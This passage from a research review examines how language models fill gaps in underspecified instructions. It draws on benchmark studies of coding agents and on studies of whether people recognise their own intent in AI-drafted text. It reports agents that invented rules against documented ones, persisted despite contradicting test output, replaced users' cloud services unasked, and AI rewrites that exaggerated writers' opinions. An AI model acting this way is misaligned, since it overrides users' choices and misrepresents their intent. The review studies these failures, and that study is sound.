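One objection is that the prior may be wrong. A model whose expectations come from ordinary shops, for example, will be least reliable in unusual ones. If the first candidate in the payment example had started at a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.3, the same log entry would have raised it only to about 0.07, and if it had started at 0, no evidence could have raised it. In their paper on inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't expect the method to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the truth.

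The model may also be wrong about the person. If it takes the owner for an expert on payments, it will read silence as a 9% chance that the shop needs the check, when the right figure is 50%, and that estimate will seem justified. In an experiment in the 2016 paper, the researchers varied how rational the robot expected the person to be, then measured how much reward it lost by not knowing what the person wanted. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from watching. One that expected perfect behaviour also did badly, because many different preferences would have led to the same perfect route. The loss was smallest between these extremes. Inverse reward design uses one simple model of designers' mistakes and doesn't allow for systematic ones, such as an owner always forgetting about network failures.

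Both theories also assume that the person already wants something definite. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true reward as one that the designer knows "implicitly". This roughly fits the shop owner, who knows that customers should pay once and lacks only a fact about timeouts that is in the logs. But some people haven't made up their minds, and one of Petridis and colleagues' participants said that people often lack a clear picture of what they want at the start. For them, a draft specification may help form the preference that the model is meant to infer.

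Several replies have followed. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a faster way to solve assistance games that no longer requires the person to be perfectly rational. In the larger games this makes solvable, the person teaches the robot, which recognises the teaching and achieves a higher reward for the person as a result. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, collect more evidence by having the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, then inferring a common one from all of them. The shop owner could similarly say what should happen after a declined card, a bank outage and a lost response, but this would bring up the missing case only if someone thought to list it.

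"Inverse Reward Design" proposes using the remaining uncertainty to choose follow-up questions for the designer. Whether a question is worth the interruption is a separate matter. All of these replies still need a prior and a picture of the person. A model can at least consider more than one picture, as in the calculation that gave 0.35, and so avoid being confidently wrong.

### Literal and liberal reading

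The case for reading instructions literally is that it is predictable, so a user who gets a bad result can find the missing line and add it. The UW PLSE post favors literal reading when assigning blame for a bad result. It describes a reviewer who gives a model a one-line request for an app showing the real-time positions of Starlink satellites, then marks the model down for a plain interface. The post calls this unfair because the request never mentioned the interface.

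However, predictability mostly benefits people who know what to write. Writing for a literal reader also takes more work. Participants in the briefing study wrote twice as much when they thought their reader was literal. One had to add explicit permission for the AI to explore, which nobody had to do for a colleague. Another feared that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated system and create a "huge dev-ops nightmare", whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something easy to maintain.

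To support liberal reading, Liu and colleagues ran the same models with two sets of instructions. One told the model to take the user's request as complete, and the other told it to treat the request as evidence of what the user wanted. For the eight strongest models, the second set raised the score of the model's first submission by 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points. But in every task in the benchmark, the user lacks some of the requirements, so the result can't show how often treating requests as evidence would lead a model to override a user who meant exactly what they wrote.

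Such users exist. Suppose the shop owner has read the logs, knows about the double charges and still wants the payment resent, because a lost sale costs more than a refund and an employee refunds duplicates every evening. The instruction has the same wording, but a model that adds the check would replace the owner's deliberate choice with what it treats as good practice.

Bayes' rule can't settle the dispute in general, because the answer depends on how many owners of each kind there are and on which mistake does more harm. But it does give a reason to treat silence and explicit statements differently. Few people would write "resend without checking" by accident, so those words should outweigh a lot of contrary evidence about what shops usually need. If they still look like a mistake, the model can point that out instead of quietly writing something else. Participants in Petridis and colleagues'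 study similarly hoped for an AI that would question flawed assumptions and clarify the request before starting work.

A more general worry is that liberal reading becomes riskier as models become more capable. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator thezvi accepts that a model has to follow the spirit of its rules and pick up implicit requests to work well. But he warns that this has unfortunate implications under enough capability and logical pressure, and compares it to Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots reason from the purpose of their laws to steering human history. The stakes are usually lower for a specification, but the mechanism is similar, since a model that is better at constructing reasons can justify more departures from the instruction.

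### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists misunderstanding the task as one way an assistant can pursue the wrong goal, such as by deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It says the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and ask where appropriate. The assistant should also follow the "chain of command", which ranks whose instructions take priority. According to thezvi's commentary on an earlier version of the spec, explicit instructions prevail over implicit ones at the same level of that ranking.

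OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in the details of an underspecified instruction while carefully controlling real-world side effects. How much the agent may guess therefore depends on the consequences. It might choose the wording of an error message freely, but should be much more careful about code that charges customers. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises among the changes. The owner's belief that a timeout means a failed payment is such a premise.

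Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), that describes the values and behaviour it wants. According to the document, Claude should avoid reading instructions too literally or too liberally. It should attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and respect their right to make decisions within their own purview.

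In its own instructions to Claude, Anthropic generally prefers explaining its reasons to giving specific rules, because a model may apply a rule badly in a situation that nobody foresaw. It grants that rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few for especially high-stakes matters. The UW PLSE post similarly advises including background to cover requirements one hasn't thought of yet.

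Both companies ask for a position between the literal and the liberal, and leave much of the weighing to the model. A model that receives the shop owner's sentence still has to estimate the probability that the owner has read the logs.

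## How models fill in what an instruction leaves out

When an instruction doesn't settle a point, a model can do what it usually does or look for clues in the project's files, logs and test runs. Its habits cover common requirements fairly well but unusual ones badly. Inspecting the project could cover the unusual ones too, but models often stop looking too early or fail to act on what they find.

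### Default choices

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, isolated models' habits by building a small web application and deleting its existing features, so that a model had nothing to imitate. They then asked four coding agents, two running on Anthropic's Claude models and two on OpenAI's GPT models, to add a feature that fetches a single task from a to-do list. The researchers studied six choices that the request left open, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text. For each choice, both options passed the tests.

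In 359 of 360 runs, the agents chose the same option as one another. It was always the most direct one, such as returning the ID exactly as the database stored it. If that option doesn't suit the user, running the request again or giving it to another company's model will probably produce the same choice.

Some defaults have larger consequences than the format of an ID. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools. The agent's most common choice was to write its own solution. When asked to add feature flags, which are switches for turning parts of a program on and off, it built a system for them instead of recommending an existing product. The user then has to maintain that system, and may not have realised there was a decision to make.

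*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models favoured particular programming languages, widely used libraries and certain cloud providers. In one of them, models replaced cloud services in existing code without being asked. This goes beyond filling a gap, because the user's code already specified which services to use.

### How often defaults meet unstated requirements

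Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often a model's default behavior happens to match what a developer needs. They studied prompts that developers write for applications, where one prompt has to work for many users. Their three tasks were giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code.

For each task, the researchers drew up 20 plausible requirements. Some came from prompts already in use, some from a model's brainstorming, and some from mistakes that smaller models had made on the task. Human annotators helped choose the final list. The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Short programs or another model checked whether each output met each requirement, and a human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of a sample of these checks.

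Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. But in 41.1% of combinations of requirement, model and prompt, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so the developer could safely leave it out.

The models did best on formatting, where they reached the 98% mark in 70.7% of cases. They reached it in just 22.9% of cases for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers when the weather may close an attraction. This figure was low although the checkers counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. The online shop's rule about timed-out payments is also conditional.

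The 41.1% depends heavily on which requirements were on the list. By default, models met 65.2% of those taken from existing prompts but only 21.5% of those found by examining mistakes, which were listed because models had missed them. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the overall figure was 25.1%. The breakdown also suggests that developers focus on the wrong requirements. They often write down what a model would do anyway, and only 14.3% of the requirements from existing prompts were conditional.

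Defaults are also unstable. How often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found that compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. These models are old now, but the problem doesn't depend on their being weak. The next version of a model may not preserve a default that a developer relies on. The same risk applies when one model writes a specification and another writes the code.

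The four agents in the to-do list experiment were far more consistent, possibly because the choices in that task had an obvious simplest option. A weather warning, by contrast, is an extra that the model has to introduce on its own.

A developer is unlikely to find a missing conditional requirement by glancing at a few outputs. Suppose the requirement matters for a fraction a of inputs, the model violates it in a fraction b of those, and the developer notices a fraction c of the violations. According to Yang and colleagues, the number of outputs the developer must read to find the problem with probability p is

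N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − abc)

If a is 0.2, b is 0.5 and the developer notices every violation, they need to review 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. They would have to repeat the review after each change to the prompt or the model.

### Stating everything

Writing every requirement down works up to a point. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, gave models the same programming problems with prompts ranging from minimal to fully detailed, and more detail consistently led to more correct programs. The most useful details were the exact form of the inputs and outputs, the handling of unusual cases, and a breakdown of the work into steps.

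Models meet each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. If a model meets each of 19 requirements 85% of the time and its misses are independent, it will meet all of them in only about 5% of its outputs (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

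Part of the decline came from conflicting requirements. For instance, it is hard to keep an explanation suitable for a beginner while fully covering error handling. In about 11% of the pairs, stating one requirement made a model more than 5% worse at the other. But models also dropped requirements that didn't obviously conflict with any others. GPT-4o almost always used analogies and examples when that was the only requirement, but its success rate fell by about 81% when there were 18 others.

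Yang and colleagues therefore tried stating fewer requirements in the prompt. They had a program search for the combination of stated requirements that led Llama 3.3 to meet the most requirements overall, including the unstated ones. The resulting prompts were more than 40% shorter and raised average performance on the requirements by 3.8%. The method requires a full list of requirements and a way to test each one, which a person typing a two-sentence request does not have.

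Newer models still have difficulty with long lists of instructions, though how much depends on the test. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports that models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With 20 instructions in the prompt, the rate was 60% for a Claude Sonnet model, 43% for a Gemini model and 20% for GPT-5-mini, and the output gave no sign that an instruction had been dropped. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) required models to satisfy every constraint at the same time, and found that all 15 models became unreliable beyond five or six. It used only constraints that a program can check, so it does not cover qualities such as accuracy or coherence. Long conversations seem to be harder still. In *ComplexIF* (2026), which spreads constraints over several messages, 14 models met 37.5% of them on average.

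How well models follow a requirement depends a good deal on whether it applies to one part of the work or all of it. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write documents from an outline in which every constraint belonged to a particular section, such as "this section should be in German". The strongest models scored close to full marks even with dozens of constraints, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1. With far fewer constraints that applied to the whole document, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 and no model scored above 0.85. The model that judged the content agreed only moderately with human judges, so small differences mean little, but the gap here is large. It suggests that a long specification is easier to follow if each line belongs to a specific part of the product. Requirements that apply everywhere, such as "never charge a customer twice", may need separate checks.

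None of this helps with requirements that the user doesn't know about. For those, the model has to look at the project.

### Copying what is already there

Models readily imitate existing code, which is the simplest form of inspection. Zhu and colleagues restored six features to their application, three for tasks and three for projects, all written in the style that the agents did not choose by default. The agents then followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs.

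The agents gave most weight to the code nearest the new feature. When the task files and the project files used different styles, they nearly always followed the task files. They adopted a style in 347 of 360 runs when three examples of it were in the task files, but in 13 when the three examples were in the project files. They had still noticed the more distant files. In one set of 45 runs, they had the conflicting code in view every time and discussed the conflict in 22. Sometimes the exact file mattered more than the number of examples. A Claude model adopted a style in 11 of 15 runs when one example was in the file that lists tasks, but never when two examples were in the other task files.

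In this part of the experiment, the request included an instruction to follow existing conventions, so it is less surprising that the agents did. But they behaved similarly in four real open-source projects without that instruction. They matched the nearby code in all 945 working solutions for one design choice and in 355 of 417 for another.

Imitating existing code usually serves the user, since most people want new code to fit the old. But code seldom shows why an earlier developer made a choice, so an agent can't easily tell a deliberate rule from a hasty shortcut. Users who want to break with the old pattern have to say so. When all the existing code followed the old pattern, a written rule that explicitly took priority over that code succeeded in 59 of 60 runs, while a code example of the new style, without the rule, succeeded in 38.

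### Working out what a project needs

Copying a style is easy because the style is visible in the code. Nothing in the shop's project mentions the need to check for an earlier payment, so a model has to infer it from the logs. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, TiGanEval, to test this kind of inference.

The benchmark has 64 tasks: 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, such as running a machine-learning experiment. Models did much of the work of building them. They started from tasks with complete instructions and rewrote each instruction from the viewpoint of a project owner who knows only part of what the project needs and may be wrong about the rest. They also left clues to the missing requirements in the code, in records of past runs, or in the program's behavior when run. Human experts then reviewed every task. Each task has five true requirements, fixed in advance, which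 a hidden program tests.

Liu and colleagues ran each model under three conditions:

- In the Full condition, the model received the complete instruction and had one submission.
- In the Partial condition, it received the incomplete instruction and had up to four submissions. Its system prompt, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, described the owner's messages as evidence and told it to inspect the project and run experiments.
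- The Literal condition also used the incomplete instruction and four submissions, but told the model to do only what the owner explicitly asked.

Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, played the owner. It answered questions from what the owner knew and could say "I do not know". When a submission failed, the model described a consequence a user would see, such as a customer being charged twice, but never stated the underlying rule.

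The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each of the eight strongest models met all five requirements.

| Model | Full | Partial, first submission | Partial, by fourth | Literal, first submission | Literal, by fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
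| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 3.1 | 23.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 10.9 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 18.8 | 39.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 6.3 | 20.3 |

These models scored 53 to 67 points lower on the first submission when given the partial instruction instead of the complete one. The Full column shows that they could usually do the work when the requirements were spelled out, so most of the loss must come from failing to discover them. Every model did better when it read the instruction as evidence than when it executed it literally, but this recovered only part of the loss.

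Models score lower on the all-or-nothing measure than on the share of requirements met. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, met 66.3% of the individual requirements on its first partial submission but completed only a quarter of the tasks. Measured by the share of requirements met, the eight models lost between 23 and 43 points.

On software tasks, the agents' first partial submissions earned 56 to 81% of the score they reached with full information, compared with 30 to 66% on research tasks. Liu and colleagues think this is because a missed software requirement tends to show up when the agent runs the program. Missing a rule about which control group an experiment needs causes no error message, so the agent has to find the rule by reading.

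### Learning from complaints

The owner's complaints mainly helped the models fix the problem just reported. Between one submission and the next, the eight models fixed 37 to 59% of the requirements behind a complaint, but at most 18% of those the owner had not yet complained about.

A complaint describes a symptom, and the model has to work out which rule was broken. In one task, the owner reported that a connection had not returned to the shared pool after a response ended. The rule was that the program must close each response exactly once, whether reading it finishes, fails or stops halfway, and must never read it after closing it. An agent that repairs only the reported path leaves most of that rule unmet, and a test of only that path will still pass.

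Another task shows how differently models can handle the same evidence. An owner called Marek asks for a nightly check that compares his company's service settings with an approved baseline. His message states one requirement, roughly that the order of the settings shouldn't matter and that a setting missing from a report shouldn't count as a change. The model has to get the other four from the project's notes and recorded runs. One is that a continuing problem should keep a single log entry rather than get a new one every night.

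Kimi-K3 worked out two of the unstated requirements before its first submission and met all five by its fourth. GPT-5.6-Luna began by meeting only the stated requirement but also reached all five, because it turned each of Marek's complaints into a general rule. GPT-5.6-Sol met two and never improved. It fixed the first symptom, received a complaint about a second symptom of the same fault, and eventually submitted unchanged work twice. Under the Literal condition, Luna failed even the requirement Marek had stated, because the details for comparing settings were in a project file.

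### Planning first

A planning mode should give an agent time to investigate the project before it edits anything. Liu and colleagues tested one with three models. In the first phase, the agent could read files, run experiments and ask the owner questions, but it could not change the project. It then wrote a plan and carried it out.

Planning never raised the share of tasks completed. It stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The share of requirements met dropped by more than 11 percentage points for Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek. For Luna it rose from 41.6% to 45.9%, but Luna averaged 44.7% in repeats of the ordinary Partial runs, so this gain may be due to chance.

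The agents tended to stop exploring too soon, and the design of the test may have made things worse. In the second phase, the agent was prompted to carry out the plan, without the earlier instruction to treat the owner's messages as evidence, so it had less reason to act on a new clue it found while coding. The owner also didn't review the plan, although the user of a spec-driven tool normally would. The result therefore counts against planning as a substitute for finding out what a project needs, but it doesn't show that written plans are useless.

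### Why the agents failed

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed Partial attempts from all 12 models they tested, including four small ones, and assigned each attempt a main cause. In 25, the agent made up a rule where the project already documented one, and defended its own version from one submission to the next. In 21, the agent ran a test whose output showed the violation but did not correct it in any of its four submissions.

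Less often, the agent fixed the reported instance but did not satisfy the general rule (11 attempts), followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it (10), or never ran the one experiment that would have settled the question (5). In 4 attempts, a repair broke something that had worked. The remaining 24 ended in a breakdown, such as endlessly repeating the same action. These breakdowns occurred mostly in the small models.

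So 72 of the 100 failures involved mishandled evidence. This gives less reason to expect that a model will correct a mistaken first reading once it opens the right file. Many of these agents kept to their reading despite having contradictory evidence in front of them, whereas human analysts who misread a customer often had no such evidence. For someone checking a specification, a list of the files an agent opened is therefore weak evidence that it used their contents.

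Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, found related failures outside software. They gave models 205 requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone. In one, two colleagues want to listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Besides connecting the earphones, the agent must make the phone send the same sound to both sides and move its balance setting, which is skewed to the right, back to the centre. The request mentions neither change, but the agent can find both options in the settings.

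The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed, so this score doesn't estimate how often everyday requests go wrong. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 scored 44.9%, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Agents again often failed because they explored too little, acting on what they could see at the start without checking calendars or settings.

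### How far the benchmark results apply

TiGanEval's design partly explains the size of the gap. Every owner lacks some of the requirements, and one step in building the tasks checked that the full and partial instructions led to different results. The gap of 53 to 67 points therefore shows how models cope when most of the important requirements are missing, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. The test included no Claude models, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models.

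The simulated owner was reliable in a narrow sense. When the researchers regenerated 30 of its messages five times each, 96% of the 150 new versions conveyed exactly what the owner had observed. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real users behave in more complicated ways, and may express a belief only in part or volunteer requirements gradually as the work goes on.

A deeper limit of the benchmark is that a high score shows a model can find the facts a project contains, but not that it can tell what a particular person wants. The project fixes the true requirements before the agent starts, and the designers were supposed to include only those any reasonable owner would need. This makes the requirements testable but leaves out matters of preference. If Marek had wanted a problem that returns after a month to reopen its old log entry, TiGanEval would still have marked reopening it as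 a failure, because the project's rule calls for a new entry.

The score also has no general penalty for additions, so an agent could meet all five requirements while adding features the owner would reject. TiGanEval therefore mostly tests for omission and distortion.

### What real sessions add

The SWE-chat analysis avoids some of these problems because its users were real. Liu and colleagues studied 100 sessions, which averaged about 17 user messages each. They found that 56% of the opening instructions were incomplete, and annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements users added later.

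That figure probably overstates what a model could work out before it starts. The annotators counted any clue that had appeared in the session by the time the user spoke, including errors from the agent's own earlier attempts. A specification written when the agent first read the instruction could not have used some of those clues, because they did not exist yet. The annotators may also have missed clues in files that nobody had opened, since they worked from the record of the session, and this would make the figure lower than it should be.

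The almost 18,000 sessions in *SWE-chat* come from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe these developers as early adopters, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. People with less programming experience may leave more, or different things, out of their instructions.

Baumann and colleagues also had a model sort the sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and meticulously corrects the agent's work. Users changed their goal partway through in only 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. Most corrections were therefore not due to a change of goal. Users corrected some ordinary coding mistakes, but they also corrected the agent for leaving out things they had wanted all along.

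The annotators found nothing in the session from which the agent could reasonably have inferred the other 48% of later requirements in Liu and colleagues' sample. An agent with better habits might have met a few of these by luck, but the user had to supply most of them.

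## Whether people recognise their intent in the finished text

When neither the instruction nor the project settles a point, the model has to guess what the user wants. An obvious way to check the guess is to show the text to the person who had the idea. In two studies that did so, people mostly liked what the model had written, but it is less clear how much their approval proves.

### Judging a specification of one's own idea

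Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, asked 50 people to describe a piece of software they wanted. For each description, GPT-4 wrote requirements from a single prompt, and a freelance expert spent up to an hour writing them without AI tools. Both produced a list of features grouped into categories. The participants rated how well each list matched their original idea on a scale from 1 to 10, without being told who had written which.

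The model's lists scored 1.12 points higher on average than the experts' lists, roughly 8.5 against 7.3. The experts' scores varied much more, so the model's higher average was partly due to it having few low scores. Participants also judged how complete each list was, but the difference in completeness was not significant.

If the experts in Hymel and Johnson's study had questions, the researchers told them that no more information was available and that they should use their best guess. The study therefore compares two guesses from the same short text, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 understands customers better than an expert does. Hymel and Johnson acknowledge that the real process usually takes weeks or months and involves a lot of discussion. The comparison is still informative, because a model that expands an instruction without help is in the same position as those experts.

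The comparison was uneven in other ways too. The prompt asked the model for at least 40 features, whereas the experts' minimum was 20. The model's lists averaged 38 features and the experts' lists averaged 33. The experts' brief also told them to be creative and think outside the box, which may have encouraged features that the participants didn't have in mind. The model's list was always "Document 01", so any preference for the first document would have helped it. Crowdbotics, the company where both researchers worked, sponsored the study.

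Participants also guessed who had written each list. The lists they attributed to a human averaged 8.5 and those they attributed to AI averaged 7.4, regardless of who actually wrote them. Participants may have liked a list more because they thought a person wrote it, or assumed a person wrote it because they liked it. In either case, the score reflects more than how well the list matched the idea. A single number also can't show whether a low-scoring list left something out, got something wrong or added something unwelcome.

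### Revising one requirement at a time

For *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 software engineering students and professionals to each write five requirements for a new programming environment. Each requirement followed the form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". GPT-4o then rewrote all 130, using what the participants had said about their education and experience. The participants compared each revision with their original on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better".

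The revisions' typical rating was "better" for alignment with intent, readability, reasoning and lack of ambiguity, and nobody rated a revision "much worse" on any of them. Alignment improved the least. When the researchers treated the 130 comparisons as independent, the effect size was 0.76 for alignment and about 0.85 for the other three. The model apparently improved people's writing somewhat more reliably than it captured what they meant.

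Participants said the revision had brought out something important they hadn't stated in 43% of cases, and that it had helped them understand their own requirement in 35%. They reported factual or logical errors in seven revisions, or 5%. Nine written comments mentioned lost meaning, lost focus or a change of subject, but 20 of the 26 participants said none of their five revisions had lost important information. One said a revision had missed the core of the requirement.

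These ratings compare the revision with the participant's own unaided sentence. If that sentence captured only part of what the participant wanted, a revision could improve on it and still contain a mistake. The participants also knew that an AI had written the revisions, and they checked one sentence at a time, which is much easier than checking a specification of several pages.

The ten experienced participants reported six of the seven errors. They judged 50 revisions and found errors in 12% of them. The 16 less experienced participants judged 80 revisions and reported one. If errors had been equally common in both sets and equally easy to see, the less experienced group should have reported nine or ten.

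Experienced people may be better at spotting inaccuracies, as Mircea and colleagues suggest, but the two groups judged different revisions. Experienced users may have written more technical requirements, which the model may have been more likely to get wrong. The study relied on the participants' own judgement, so nobody knows how many errors the novices overlooked. The earlier experiment by Mund and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this, since none of the students noticed a subtle falsehood planted in a specification.

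### Adopting a detail on reading it

Suppose a line in the specification for the shop's retry module requires an email to the customer after every failed attempt. The owner has never thought about emails but approves the line because it looks sensible. We can't tell from the approval whether the model discovered an unspoken wish or the owner acquired the wish by reading the line.

People can defend a choice they didn't make, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to read pairs of AI responses and pick the better one. In 200 trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant picked an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, then praised the "specific and accurate information"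 in the swapped answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet.

Wu's participants had little reason to care about these texts, whereas the shop owner cares about the shop. Having a stake seems to help, but according to Wu, people in earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes still noticed only between a third and a half of the reversals. Some of Wu's participants who reported nothing wrong still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they hadn't entirely forgotten what they preferred.

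In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people and analysed 1,291 sessions in which participants wrote about the effects of social media on society. A deliberately biased assistant suggested how to continue the text. Writers often read suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then considered whether they agreed with a suggestion instead of what they would have written without it. Suggested topics tended to appear in their essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

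The writers nevertheless felt in full control, because they could always edit the result. A user reading a draft specification can also change any line, so they may feel in control even if they change nothing. The comparison is limited because the assistant in this study used an old model and interrupted people while they were writing, which is probably more disruptive than presenting a finished draft.

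### Preferring a text that changes the message

In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 adults in the UK each write paragraphs on three political proposals without help. For each proposal, a model then wrote a paragraph from either the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the model's version until it reflected their opinion.

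Writers made edits in only 23% of cases, and most were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own text did.

More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers did not object to seeming clearer or better informed, but they disliked the idea of seeming more extreme.

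The changes were larger when the writer had supplied less. Across 20 scales, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model worked from a rating alone, 10.2 when it worked from bullet points, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote one. A one-sentence instruction for a piece of software is closer to the rating or the bullet points than to the full paragraph.

The researchers tested whether people approve such texts because they don't know that the model changes their message. In a new group of 669 writers, some saw a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred the AI version.

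Röttger and colleagues then generated several drafts and used trained scoring models to select the one likely to stay closest to the writer's own stance. This reduced the exaggeration by 55%, but writers preferred the AI text in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The selected drafts also made writers seem less confident and less clear, which probably explains the drop. A developer who chose between the two methods by writers' preferences alone would have picked the one that exaggerated more.

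These results don't carry over directly to specifications. Readers' impressions are an indirect measure of what a writer thinks, and some writers may have understated their views when writing alone. The writers also had little at stake. A shop owner whose customers could be charged twice has more reason to read the text carefully than someone paid to write about politics.

### Polished text that feels familiar

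A model needs very little information to write requirements that people find familiar. In *Adapt the Object to the Subject*, Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues (2026) asked 31 practitioners to name their field and describe a system in one or two sentences. GPT-5.5 generated requirements for that system within seconds. The participants then rated these requirements mixed with others from public datasets, without being told where any came from.

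One question was whether participants could imagine encountering the requirement in their own work. According to the researchers' statistical model, the most likely answer was "strongly agree" for a generated requirement (about 57%) and "strongly disagree" for one from the public datasets (about 36%). The AI model that generated the requirements had almost no information about the participants' projects, so the familiarity must have come mostly from its general knowledge of such systems. Participants could find a requirement plausible without wanting it, and the researchers didn't ask them what they wanted.

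The researchers also inserted defects, such as subjective language, passive voice and weak verbs like "may", into some of the generated requirements. This had no measurable effect on the ratings. Many defects of this kind do little harm to readers who know the context, so the participants were not necessarily careless. But a weak verb can matter. If the shop's specification states that the module "may" check for an earlier payment, a developer could leave the check out.

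### Needs the customer never mentioned

A requirements engineer could reply that the purpose of elicitation is to bring out needs the customer hasn't expressed, so the 43% of revisions that surfaced something important are a success. Figures in *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath, 2022) support this reply. Analysts interviewed a fictional customer who had studied about 50 requirements as the initial idea for a system. Each analyst held two interviews, two weeks apart, and then wrote 50 to 60 requirements.

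The researchers examined the work of 30 analysts. Depending on the measure, only 30 to 38% of the requirements came entirely from the initial ideas. Another 54 to 63% refined those ideas, and 12 to 20% were completely new. For instance, the analysts added requirements for security and privacy, which the customer hadn't considered at first. The researchers conclude that analysts create requirements together with customers rather than simply collecting them.

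An addition the person would endorse is not drift, as the reply says. But a customer in an interview can redirect an idea while it is still open. Someone who reads a finished draft sees one version of each idea, and leaving a line alone takes less effort than thinking of an alternative. Ferrari and colleagues also measured where the requirements came from, not whether the customer wanted them, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the additions were good.

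A person's approval of a detail is good evidence of intent if they would still endorse that detail after considering it properly. The shop owner who approved the emails might change their mind on learning that the checkout page could show the same message, or that one customer would have received four emails in a minute. Neither Hymel and Johnson nor Mircea and colleagues went back to their participants later or let them try the software. Approval also can't reveal requirements that the person doesn't know about, such as those behind the large losses when Liu and colleagues tested finished work.

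### Scoring content separately from form

One way to reduce the influence of a text's polish is to ask about each part of the request separately. Peng (2026), in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, distinguishes whether a text includes a type of information from whether that information matches what the user meant. For example, if somebody wants an analysis of competitors for large business clients and the model describes the target audience as ordinary consumers, the text includes a target audience but not the one the user meant.

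Peng used 30 tasks in travel planning, business analysis and technical documentation. Each task had a complete prompt that covered eight dimensions: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how the result should feel. Seven other versions each left out one dimension other than "what". Six models answered the prompts in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, which gave 2,880 outputs.

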